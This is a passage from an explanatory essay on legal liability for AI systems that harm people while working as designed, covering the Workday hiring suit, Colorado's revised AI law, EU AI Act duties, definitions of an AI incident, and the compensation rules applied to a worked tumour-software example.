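In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She treated the use of one recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a unified policy, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*. This gives claimants an advantage over people turned down by many different recruiters, whose separate prejudices would be hard to combine in one case.

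The EEOC had earlier backed Mobley, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. According to HR Dive, Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, a view two appeals courts elsewhere have taken. The judge nevertheless allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed in March 2026, as Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports. She ruled on another motion to dismiss in June, but lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a ruling on the merits. Mobley still has to prove that the tools disadvantage anyone.

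### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk management programmes. Alston & Bird report that the AI company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case. The state replaced the law before it took effect.

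The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the loss of this duty and of several safety and testing requirements. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people when it uses automated technology to influence decisions about things like jobs, loans or housing. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the technology's role. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and to provide a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

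These rights help people whose data are wrong more than people harmed by a rule that works as designed. A candidate who loses out because of the distance rule would find her address recorded accurately, and the law does not require companies to correct a score or prediction. She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The new law allows such claims against both developers and deployers, and divides fault between them by how much each contributed. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

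### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The duties cover both bias and harm:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take steps against them |
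| Robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk |
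| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Set out before first use which groups the system could harm, how, and what to do if it does |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Tell the authorities about certain harms |

The first two duties concern bias, although the Act never defines the word. They apply only where a bias could hurt someone, so they would not cover a fault that merely sends reminders on the wrong day. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This partly solves the problem of organisations that can't test their systems because they have deleted all records of who belongs to which group.

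The risk management duty also covers harm that doesn't involve bias. A provider has to consider how the system could harm people, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and must first try to remove or reduce those risks through design. It also has to consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The recruitment company's distance rule would belong in this analysis.

Only some deployers have to do the fundamental rights assessment: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover. A municipality that hires with AI must therefore assess whom the system could harm, but an ordinary private employer using the same software does not have to.

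These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. General discrimination law applies in the meantime.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds such a system, it must require the company to remove the risk.

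### Whether an incident requires a malfunction

Governments and researchers collect reports of AI incidents partly to learn from them. If an incident had to involve a malfunction, their records would leave out every harm from a system that worked as designed.

Neither of the main definitions of an AI incident requires a malfunction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, violations of human rights and damage to communities. The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of a shorter list of harms, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

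The shorter list leaves out some harms. If an AI system's correct output delays a diagnosis and the patient dies, this could be a serious incident. If 50 people each wait a month longer for a routine appointment, the delay probably isn't one, unless it breaks a discrimination law. The OECD definition could cover those 50 people if the wait harms their health.

Discrimination is also harder to recognise than a death, because an unequal effect breaks EU law only if it cannot be justified. A provider that considers its ranking justified will report nothing, even though the purpose of reporting is to let someone else check. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of a serious incident, but it may never learn that a rejected candidate suffered one.

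### Intended use and responsibility

Legal duties often depend on what a provider says its system is for, so providers have a reason to describe their systems modestly, as the vendor of the municipality's recruitment tool did. Brännström and colleagues found that responsibility for the remaining risks could in practice shift to the deployer. They recommend comparing the responsibilities each party declares with the influence it actually has on the decision.

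Lawmakers have limited how much a vendor can reduce its responsibility by describing its system modestly. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions. Colorado holds a developer liable when a deployer uses the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A vendor therefore gains little by writing "support only" in the manual if its salespeople promise a finished shortlist. Sponsors of the Colorado law wanted developers and deployers to be responsible only for the intended use, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. In Colorado, then, the fact that a system worked as designed is part of what makes its developer liable.

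The EU's highest court rejected a similar defence in 2023. Schufa, a German credit agency, produced scores but left lending decisions to banks, and it argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected borrower could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency claimed it hadn't made the decision.

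A statement of intended use can still shift responsibility fairly. If a vendor sells a tool for sorting applications to office jobs and warns against other uses, a hospital that uses it to choose surgeons should answer for the result. Under the AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shift is much less fair when the statement depends on the deployer doing something it cannot do. A recruiter with 2,000 applicants and no time to read their answers will follow the ranking, and a vendor that sells its tool for this situation can foresee that.

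### Whether anyone should pay for harm without a malfunction

If companies were liable only for malfunctions, a company could avoid compensating the people its system harmed by writing a narrow specification and building the system to meet it. The company also usually knows far more about the system than the people it affects, so it can better prevent the harm.

The main argument against is that companies may withdraw systems that do good if they must pay everyone whom those systems leave worse off. Consider again the tumour software, which misses 12 cases where doctors missed 20 and a retrained version would miss 6. Suppose each missed tumour would cost its maker €200,000 in compensation, and retraining costs €500,000. (Assume also that doctors who make an honest mistake owe nothing, and that the retrained version finds everything the current one does.)

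| The maker pays for | Compensation for the current version | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions only | Nothing | It has no financial reason to retrain |
| Every tumour the software misses | €2.4 million | It retrains and still pays €1.2 million, or withdraws the software and patients return to doctors who miss 20 |
| Tumours that the retrained version would have found | €1.2 million | It retrains and owes nothing more |

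The third rule, which is roughly the rule for design defects, works best here. Its weakness is that a court has to decide what the better design would have achieved, which is easy in an invented example but can take years of expert evidence in a real case. Also, alternatives that look obvious after an injury may not have been obvious before it.

Opponents of disparate impact also object that companies will protect themselves by making decisions based on race. The Federal Trade Commission gave this as a reason for its own withdrawal, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Some remedies do carry this risk. The scheduling method that nearly eliminated the racial gap in waiting times used patients' race, so an American clinic that adopted it could face a claim of disparate treatment. But the objection has little force against dropping a distance rule for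 remote jobs or predicting illness instead of cost, since neither change treats anyone differently because of race.

Liability for avoidable harm also leaves some injured people without compensation. Suppose a hospital is right to use diagnostic software, but even the best available software misses a patient's tumour that her doctors would have found. Nobody is to blame for the harm to her. Some EU countries already have schemes that compensate people harmed by medicines that are not defective, according to the directive's preamble. A similar fund for medical software could pay this patient without a court finding anyone at fault.
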